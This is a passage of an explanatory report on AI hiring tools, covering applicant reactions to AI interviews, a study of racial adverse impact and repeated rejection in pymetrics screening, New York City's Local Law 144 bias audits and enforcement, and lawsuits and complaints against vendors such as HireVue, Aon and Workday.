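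Wang and colleagues also cite a Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Actual applicants objected much less. In the American experiment, telling applicants that AI would score their interview made little difference to how many completed it. In the Philippines, 78% of applicants who chose an interviewer picked the AI, and only about 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine. Applicants accepted job offers at similar rates in both groups.

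The choice in the Philippines was partly about convenience, since the AI could interview people straight away. Applicants also knew that a human would make the decision, which is the feature American job seekers valued most. They were looking for call-centre work in a country where that is a major industry, so Americans might choose differently. Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall, although the AI felt less natural. Among survey respondents, 3% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 6% after a human one, but only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

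Candidates seem to object to AI less in practice than in surveys, but they seem to dislike recording themselves more than employers might expect. An AI interviewer that responds to what people say might keep some applicants whom a recorded interview puts off. To test this, an employer would have to randomly assign applicants for the same job to one format or the other, which none of these experiments did.

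### Rejected applicants and other employers

The retail study followed only the people the stores hired, so it cannot show whether applicants who missed out on a job because of the test found other work or kept applying. Aka and colleagues did look at unsuccessful applicants. Five months later, 21% of those who had failed the AI interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. But people who finish a long interview may be looking harder for work, so we can't tell from this difference how the interview affected their prospects.

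A test that helps one employer can also hurt another. Suppose two shops recruit from the same 100 people, and the first adopts a test that finds the ten most likely to stay. Its turnover falls, but the second shop must hire from the other 90, and its turnover may rise. A study of the first shop would show only the improvement. If the test instead directs people to jobs that suit them, both shops could benefit. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by introducing a test in randomly chosen towns and following all the applicants and employers there.

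Employers also don't pay for candidates' time. In the second micro1 experiment, applicants spent about 4,170 hours on AI interviews. The researchers estimate that recruiters saved 78 hours, or one for every 53 that candidates spent. If ten employers each asked for a 40-minute interview, a candidate who applied to all of them would spend nearly seven hours on interviews.

Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer can hurt some of them. In the Philippines, those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average than those who chose a person, so an employer could treat the choice itself as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, applicants gain from having the choice if employers ignore it. But if employers take it into account,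 weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random, even when those applicants know that employers will consider their choice.

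## Outcome data from tools in use: adverse impact and repeated rejection

An employer sees only its own hiring decisions, but pymetrics, whose games screened applicants for 156 employers, could tell whether several of them had turned away the same person. Bommasani and colleagues analysed its records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the pymetrics models recommended racial groups at fairly similar rates, but in a minority of positions they recommended Black or Asian applicants much less often than others. Some people were not recommended for any position they applied for.

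Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not change or block the findings. The study's funding included a National Science Foundation grant and a Stanford fellowship, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. Harver, which had bought pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

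### Similar on average, unequal by position

The first two columns of figures treat all applications as one pool. The others test each position separately.

| Group | Share recommended | Impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
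| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

When the data for all jobs are pooled, every group passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had published the same conclusion, also from pooled data. But the federal Guidelines apply to each job separately, because a fair test for salespeople doesn't help someone who applies to be an accountant.

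Pooling can hide even large gaps. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Both jobs break the four-fifths rule, one by disadvantaging Black applicants and the other by disadvantaging white applicants, but the two groups' selection rates are equal when the jobs are pooled.

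In the pymetrics data the gaps mostly ran in one direction, so they did not cancel out like this. Instead, pooling hid the positions with large gaps among many with small ones. Suppose there are ten equally popular positions. For nine of them, the test recommends 57% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and for the tenth it recommends 36% and 60%. The pooled ratio is 0.92, even though the ratio for the tenth position is 0.6.

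### How the researchers tested each position

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if it met two conditions. The impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be larger than chance would easily produce. For the second condition they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A gap counts if z is at least 1.96. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants are recommended for a position. With 40 white and 10 Black applicants, z is 1.1, so the gap doesn't count. With 400 and 100, z is 3.6, so it does.

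When researchers run this test on hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. The correction in the last column of the first table sets a stricter standard, so that on average no more than about 5% of the positions it flags should be false alarms, or about four of the 82 flagged for Black applicants. The uncorrected figure still matters to employers, because a regulator or a plaintiff can single out one position without testing 771 others.

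The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, out of 1,746 in the records. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The 82 flagged positions are 4.7% of all 1,746, but nobody knows how many of the 974 excluded positions would have failed the test with enough data.

About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. For Asian applicants, the figures are 15% and 19%. (The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, though Stanford University's summary gives them as shares of applicants.) These shares may be so much higher than 10.6% and 5.3% partly because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

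If every group applying to the flagged positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have led to a recommendation. For Black applicants, that is about 29 more recommendations per 100 applications to those positions.

The method could exaggerate the gaps a little. In each position, the researchers compared a group with whichever group had the highest rate, and the highest of several rates is often partly due to luck. Their formula doesn't account for this because it treats the comparison group as chosen in advance. But if this were the main explanation for the gaps, many positions should also show adverse impact against white applicants, and only four of 877 did after correction.

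Sex alone made little difference, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men after correction. But when sex and race were considered together, 51% of Black women had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women, and 41% of Black men had applied to at least one with adverse impact against Black men. Auditing sex and race separately would miss some of these cases.

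Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by occupation, occurring in eight of 48 computing and mathematical positions and two of 64 sales positions. More than half of the positions had no occupation on record, so the comparison between occupations is uncertain.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from those who don't.

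The applicants also came from around the world, and London was the most common city. The four-fifths rule has no legal force there, so American law may not cover many of the flagged positions. Even for an American job, the employer could defend the test as job-related, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether it was. They couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps.

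Nobody has explained why the gaps arose. The games include no questions about race, and the models did not use it. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that the team does not know the cause and that nobody can fix a disparity without finding what caused it.

### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means that an applicant fails everywhere they apply. Some of it would happen by chance even if every employer decided independently. If each of four positions rejects 42% of its applicants, about the average for pymetrics, the chance of failing all four is

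0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.03

Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about one in 6,000 if rejections were independent and every position had the average rejection rate. Bommasani and colleagues instead calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, which gives a fairer comparison for people who applied to selective positions. For every number of applications they examined, more people were rejected for all their positions than this baseline predicted.

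The 4% figure for ten applications represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is more reliable, since it comes from 35,712 people, of whom roughly 3,600 failed all four times. Of the 3.4 million applicants, 84% applied only once, so their results can't show repeated rejection.

One cause of repeated rejection was that pymetrics reused an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so two employers could judge the same few minutes of play, sometimes with the same model. The researchers found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, but very few people applied to both employers in any of these pairs. Most repeated rejections must therefore have come from different models that weighed the same gameplay in similar ways.

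Letting people replay the games sooner would help someone who played badly on one day, but it would do much less for someone whose usual way of playing gets low scores from most of the models.

### Would separate employers have rejected the same people?

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which applications led to a callback. The independence baseline worked well in this experiment. It predicted that 33% of invented applicants with four applications would hear from nobody, and the actual figure was 29%. For those with twelve applications, it predicted 3.7%, and the actual figure was 4.7%. These differences are no larger than chance would produce.

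The 108 companies ignored about three-quarters of the applications, while the pymetrics models rejected about two in five. Yet after ten applications, the share of applicants who had failed everywhere was about the same, at 3% and 4%.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections may be specific to systems in which one vendor evaluates everyone. The comparison supports this less strongly than it seems, because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their applications to be about equally attractive, apart from details such as names that signalled race or sex, and real applicants differ far more. If 108 employers independently interviewed the same real people, they would probably also agree that some were weak, and those people would be rejected more often than the baseline predicts.

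In the pymetrics records, applicants rejected for one position were more likely to be rejected for others, but the records don't show how much of this came from using a single vendor and how much from real differences between applicants. To separate the two, researchers would need to follow the same people through applications for positions that use different vendors. They would also need to know how the rejected people perform at work. Repeated rejection partly reflects useful information if the games predict performance well, but if they predict it badly, the same mistake can keep a person out of several jobs, whereas employers assessing applicants separately would at least make different mistakes.

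### A simulation of applications that people never made

The researchers also used the models to find out how people would have fared in positions they had never applied to. They drew a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and pymetrics ran their gameplay through 495 models. This worked for only 939 of the applicants because the company had changed its systems over the years.

The least successful of the 939 people got a recommendation from 52 models, or 11%. This is only partly reassuring, because some of those models were for jobs that the person would not want or could not do.

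The researchers therefore ran a more realistic version. If Ana applied only to a bank, and someone else applied to the same bank and to an insurer, the researchers assumed that Ana might also have applied to the insurer. This gave each person a list of 145 models on average, compared with 1.2 in reality. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's list and counted how many people failed with every model drawn for them.

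It took 25 applications to bring that share below one in 1,000. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. In the real records, only 19 of the 3.4 million people made 20 or more applications to pymetrics positions.

Averages also don't show how much the risk differs between people. The least successful person in the sample would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by every one of 25 models drawn at random from the full 495, while someone recommended by half of the models would have almost no chance of this.

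The study counts "do not recommend" as a rejection, though employers may not have rejected every applicant who got that result. The average position had 2,404 applicants, so recruiters were unlikely to read the applications of people the software had turned down. But Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking. Failing with pymetrics also does not exclude anyone from the labour market, since most employers never used it.

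The results also come from one vendor, pymetrics, and one format, games. Candidates who take two HireVue interviews give new answers to new questions, so they get a second chance that pymetrics candidates had to wait 330 days for. However, models trained on the same raters' marks might make the same mistakes at many employers. HireVue has far more customers than pymetrics, so its records would be the most useful to study next. The pymetrics records end in 2022, and Harver may have changed the models since.

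### The audit that pymetrics had already passed

In a pymetrics-funded audit published in 2021, Wilson and colleagues found that the company's bias test worked as described. Bommasani and colleagues, whose own records cover 555 models, report that the audit examined seven, all of which pymetrics had constrained during training to avoid adverse impact.

The two studies' findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics carried out its test before releasing a model, while Bommasani and colleagues examined what happened when real people applied. Pymetrics ran its test on a mixed group from its own database. Black and white applicants for a software job in one city may play the games differently from people of the same race in that group, so a model that passes the test before release can still fail it with real applicants.

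Pymetrics knew of this problem and said it repeated the test on real applicants after launch. These checks may have corrected some models, but the records don't show what would have happened without them, and 82 positions still had adverse impact. The 2021 audit described the vendor's procedure correctly, but an employer that relied on it could still have been wrong about adverse impact in its own jobs.

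### What New York City requires

New York City is the first place to require employers to publish this kind of outcome data. The city enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021, according to the entry *NYC Local Law 144* in AGORA's database of AI laws. The law took effect in July 2023.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three duties for employers that use a covered tool:

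- An independent auditor must carry out a bias audit every year, with impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- Candidates must receive notice that the employer uses the tool and what it assesses.

The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a city agency, enforces the law.

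Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face a discrimination case under other laws. The audits do not cover age or disability. The notice must tell candidates how to request a different assessment, but the employer only has to grant the request if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

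The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same HireVue test and only one have to publish an audit, depending on how they use the score. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a test is covered.

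For tools that produce a score, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can understate a test's adverse impact when employers use a higher cutoff. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it selects about 11.7% of one group and 8.3% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.7.

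City rules also let vendors combine data from many employers, and in the city's own example, the auditor merges all of it into one table. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this kind of pooling hid the gaps at pymetrics.

### Which tools appear in the published audits

The city keeps no central collection of bias audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for them and found 116, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring software. The 116 audits cover tools from 22 vendors, and the paper names at least 13 of them. The table groups those 13 by what their products appear to do, based mainly on the products' names.

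| Type of tool | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Tests or interviews that score candidates | HireVue, Bryq, Suited |
| Chat-based recruiting tools | Paradox |
| Detection of cheating in coding tests | HackerRank |
| Matching, ranking or screening of applications | ADP, Beamery, Covey, Eightfold, HiredScore, Landed, RippleMatch, Sense |

Most of the named vendors therefore sell application-sorting software rather than hiring tests, but Bryq and Suited sell question-based assessments. The list includes no specialist in games. Neither pymetrics nor Harver appears on it, though either could be among the vendors that the paper doesn't name.

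HireVue's share is much larger if we count audits instead of vendors. Four employers (JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington) posted audits of its tools, often with a separate audit for each score or job. Gerchick and colleagues found an odd way of calculating impact ratios in 54% of all audits and attributed every case but one to HireVue tools, so HireVue seems to account for about half of the collection. Some of its audits cover a score for adaptability, and others cover personality traits such as agreeableness. We can't tell from the audits' titles whether candidates answered interview questions or played a game, so we can't sort even this relatively well-documented vendor's results by format.

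### What the audits report

Of the 116 audits, 53% include at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

One ratio below 0.8 in an audit is limited evidence of adverse impact, because an audit that covers every category contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of such audits would contain at least one. Of the group-level results with a low ratio, 41% involved a non-white group whose rate was below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

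Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and in several these people outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were successful, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

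Suppose an audit lists 100 Black applicants, of whom 50 succeeded, and another 100 applicants of unknown race. The published success rate for Black applicants would be 50%. But if all the unknown applicants were Black, the true rate could be anywhere from 25%, if they all failed, to 75%, if they all succeeded.

With these limits, 70% of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group and failed, which is very unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures show how little an audit can establish when many applicants' race is unknown. Neither estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

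Some audits have more basic faults:

- In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants. One gave imaginary applicants random scores, which says nothing about the tool.
- Different employers posted some identical results for HireVue tools, probably because the auditor had pooled their data. A reader who looks up JetBlue's audit can't tell how many of the people in it applied to JetBlue.
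- Only 13 of the 25 reports found for 2023 had a counterpart for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers replaced the old report at the same web address, so the earlier figures vanished unless somebody had saved them.
- The job was missing from 62% of the audits, which makes the position-by-position test that exposed the pymetrics gaps impossible.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

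### Employers that publish nothing

The published audits are also an unusual sample, because most employers haven't posted any. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

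The other 253 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that their recruiters don't rely on it enough for the law to apply, or may send notices only to people who have applied. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignore the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one other had stopped using the tools for New York jobs. The employers in the sample mostly hire graduates for professional jobs, so shops and warehouses may differ.

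An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365), and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 would give plaintiffs their first piece of evidence, so the employer's lawyers might reasonably advise risking the fine instead of publishing.

There is some evidence that employers withhold unfavourable audits. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Wright and colleagues recount that several auditors in those interviews had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. People in the industry also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. By contrast, only nine of the 386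 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

Selective publication would make the available audits too favourable, but nobody can say by how much without seeing the unpublished ones. The pymetrics records don't have this problem because they include every position the company scored.

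### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective after reviewing the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which audits HireVue's tools and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

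Candidates rarely complain. Someone who fails a test usually can't tell whether the law covers it, and an employer that hasn't posted a notice gives them no reason to suspect a violation. A complaint-based system will therefore detect fewer problems at employers that disclose less.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. The companies came from lists compiled by the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union researchers, so all of them had published an audit. The comparison shows that the department missed faults in published audits, but it does not cover employers that had published none.

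The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

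That may change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, with more money and staff. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. For Local Law 144, the most useful change would be for the department to question employers that have posted no audit, since it can already read the posted audits online.

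## Complaints, lawsuits and rules: who answers for a faulty test

New York City's law puts its duties on employers, but candidates and campaigners have also brought complaints and lawsuits against vendors. None of the main complaints about video interviews, questionnaires or games has yet led to a ruling on whether the test itself was unlawful. One case settled, another is at an early stage in court, and regulators have announced no findings in the rest. The most important rulings on vendors' liability come from a lawsuit over software that sorts applications.

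### Video interviews

In November 2019 the privacy group EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate HireVue. EPIC alleged that HireVue deceived people by denying that it used facial recognition while its software analysed their faces. The dispute was partly over the term "facial recognition", which often means identifying a person, whereas HireVue was scoring expressions. EPIC also called the secret scoring unfair. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

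The FTC never announced any action. HireVue stopped analysing faces four months after the complaint, for what it says were its own reasons, so nobody ruled on whether the old product was lawful.

A newer complaint concerns a candidate whose speech HireVue's software may have misinterpreted. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Public Justice and two other organisations filed it with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency in March 2025 (Public Justice, 2025). The candidate, D.K., is a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the software company Intuit since 2019 and helped lead a team of about 400 tax associates. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview.

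According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had already warned Intuit that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. She asked for a person to caption the interview. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which contained mistakes. The assessment took about three hours. Intuit rejected her, and she later received an email with advice to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

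The complaint combines two claims:

- Intuit failed to make the questions accessible. This depends on what D.K. asked for and what Intuit provided, and it would stand even if a person had scored every answer.
- HireVue's software probably transcribed her speech badly and gave her a lower score. The ACLU infers this from research in which several speech recognition systems got about every other word from deaf speakers wrong. It does not quote D.K.'s transcript or score.

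Intuit denied the allegations and said it accommodates all applicants. HireVue said that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring for this interview. If that is true, the second claim has no basis. D.K. inferred that the software had analysed her answers from the feedback email's generic wording and return address, which are weak evidence. Neither agency has announced a finding.

The lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS relied on an unusual Massachusetts law that forbids employers to give applicants a lie detector test and requires every job application in the state to carry a notice of the ban. Brendan Baker applied to CVS for a supply chain job in January 2021 and completed a HireVue interview. Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) argues that the interview was a lie detector test, because the ban covers any device or written examination that purports to detect deception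 or diagnose someone's honesty.

Baker pointed to interview questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" and to a HireVue blog post that offered employers a way to "scale your lie detection". He also alleged that HireVue used software from Affectiva to track facial expressions. But HireVue says it dropped facial analysis ten months before Baker applied, so this allegation would be true only if CVS was still using an older model.

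CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, arguing that applicants had no right to sue over it and that Baker had suffered no harm. The judge refused in early 2024. JD Supra's *Compliance Check* explains that the court accepted that Baker could not make an informed choice about taking part without the notice. The ruling did not decide whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector test. Baker settled his individual claims that July, according to Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024), and the terms are confidential.

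The notice claim could be expensive for employers even if they use no AI. The law sets minimum damages of $500 per violation, so 10,000 applications without the notice could cost an employer $5 million. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that within two months of the settlement, Baker's lawyers had filed two more proposed class actions against retailers over missing notices. The ban itself may also threaten some questionnaires more than it threatens video interviews. It expressly covers written examinations, and an integrity questionnaire comes closer to a "diagnostic opinion" on honesty than a score for teamwork does.

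### Questionnaires and games

Aon, an insurance broker and consultancy that also sells hiring tests, faces complaints about all three formats. The ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) asks the FTC to investigate three products:

- ADEPT-15 is a personality questionnaire. The ACLU alleges that it disadvantages autistic people and others whose disabilities affect how they answer.
- vidAssess is a video interview. Its AI looks for remarks that match the traits in ADEPT-15, as Legal Dive reports, so any fault in how the questionnaire defines a good candidate could carry over to the interview.
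- gridChallenge is a game that measures cognitive ability. In Aon's own study, Black test-takers had the lowest average scores.

The ACLU argues that Aon deceives employers by advertising its tests as fair and free of adverse impact. Aon has said that its tests follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks. The FTC has not announced any action.

A lawsuit over two of Aon's tests, ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge, reached a federal court in Illinois in December 2025. The plaintiff, Dustin Jones, is a biracial man with autism, depression and other diagnoses. In February 2023 he applied to MarketStar, a company that runs sales teams for other businesses, and took both tests. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) accuses MarketStar and Aon of race and disability discrimination, and he asks to represent other applicants who took Aon's tests. No ruling has been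 reported.

The evidence on race comes from two studies by Aon, one of 350 people who played gridChallenge and one of about 8,000 who took a similar test called GAME. In both, Black test-takers scored about half a standard deviation lower than white test-takers on average. Whether a gap of this size breaks the four-fifths rule depends on the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve, an employer that passed half of its white applicants would pass about 31% of its Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.62. If it passed 90% of white applicants, it would pass about 78% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.87.

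The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, but Jones's lawyers incorrectly apply it to average scores. They argue that the tests fail the rule because Black test-takers' average score was less than four-fifths of the highest group's average. If Aon added 100 points to everybody's score and to the pass mark, the averages would move closer together in percentage terms, but the same people would pass. To show that the tests fail the rule, Jones will need MarketStar's records of who advanced.

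Jones will also need to show that he was rejected because of the tests. The complaint describes a system that automatically rejects low scorers, but he spoke to a recruiter and several other MarketStar staff. If those interviews followed the tests, as the complaint suggests, his scores did not trigger an automatic rejection. The complaint states only as a belief that his scores influenced the final decision. The evidence on disability is even weaker. The complaint cites no study comparing the scores of disabled and other applicants, and it faults Aon for never having done one.

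### Can a candidate sue the vendor?

American discrimination law was written mainly for employers, employment agencies and unions, so lawyers have to fit an assessment vendor into a category the law already recognises. In both the Intuit and MarketStar cases, they argue that the vendor is an employment agency, the employer's agent, or an "indirect employer" because it controls access to the job. The ACLU also alleges that HireVue violated Colorado law by aiding and abetting Intuit.

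*Mobley v. Workday* has tested the first two categories. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age, sex and disability. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday denies this. The disputed features compare CVs with job postings, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants. None is a test in the sense used here, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a test vendor.

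The court ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly handed over their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Test vendors don't usually recruit either, so the agent argument looks more promising against them. It would be strongest where software rejects everyone below a threshold, as pymetrics' did for some employers, and weakest where a recruiter considers the score along with the rest of the application.

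On 22 June 2026 the court went further under California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge disagreed, holding that an agent is directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. The judge relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that gave job applicants medical screenings. That company's business resembles a test vendor's more closely than Workday's does.

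Workday designs and runs its software from California, so California law may protect applicants who live elsewhere. It would not automatically protect someone in Texas who took a test from HireVue, which is based in Utah.

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated, or that Workday was in fact an agent. In these rulings, the judge was deciding whether to dismiss the claims, which meant assuming that the plaintiff's facts were true and asking whether the law would then allow the claims. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group case, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as having a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action, and the hearing is on 9 March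 2027.

The plaintiffs suing Eightfold, which sells software that matches applicants to jobs, argue that its evaluations are like background checks, so applicants should be able to see and dispute the data behind them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The lawsuit does not allege discrimination. *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* (Rumage, 2026) describes it as a test of whether hiring platforms must follow the rules for background checks. Eightfold says that it uses data supplied by candidates and its customers. No ruling has been reported yet.

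If the plaintiffs win, candidates might use the same argument against test vendors without having to prove bias. But a vendor could reply that it collects answers directly from the candidate, whereas a background-check company gathers information from elsewhere.

### Why the rules affect the formats unequally

Since 2020, Illinois has required employers that analyse video interviews with AI to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. An applicant can have the video deleted within 30 days of asking. However, the employer does not have to offer another kind of interview to someone who refuses, and the law itself sets no penalty.

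The law applies only to video. An employer can have software score a personality questionnaire or the timing of a candidate's taps in a game without asking for this consent, even though what a game measures is harder for the candidate to guess. AI phone interviews also seem to fall outside the law, although they may use the same questions and scoring as video interviews.

The European Union's AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance applies the ban to recruitment. Biometric data include facial expressions and tone of voice but not the words in a transcript, so a vendor may not score how nervous a candidate looks but may score their written or transcribed answers. The ban is a serious obstacle to the kind of video analysis that HireVue has abandoned, but it hardly affects ordinary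 questionnaires or games that record only choices and response times.

Disability law is the greater problem for those two formats. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts hiring tests in three ways:

- An employer may not give applicants a medical examination before making a job offer.
- A test that screens out disabled people, or tends to, must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.
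- The results must reflect the skill that the test is meant to measure, and not an impairment of the candidate's senses, speech or movement.

The first problem is whether a personality questionnaire counts as a medical examination. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness, did count, even though the employer was only choosing people for promotion. Jones sued in a district bound by that ruling. The comparison with the Minnesota test favors Aon, because it sells ADEPT-15 to measure traits at work. Jones's lawyers will have to show that ADEPT-15's questions do much the same thing as a clinical test.

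Games that measure reaction time raise the third problem. If someone with a tremor taps the screen late, the software may record a slow decision even though the person decided quickly. The employer could offer more time or a different test, but the candidate has to know that speed matters before asking, and asking reveals a disability before the employer makes a hiring decision. D.K. requested captions but was afraid that asking to skip the HireVue interview would hurt her chances.

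A disabled candidate can bring such a claim without an impact ratio, because the law protects an individual whom a test screens out. The vendors' usual bias checks compare large groups by sex and race, so they are a poor defence. Disabilities differ so much that a test could work for most disabled people and still be useless for assessing someone with a particular condition.

### The law in December 2026

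| Law | What it covers | In force |
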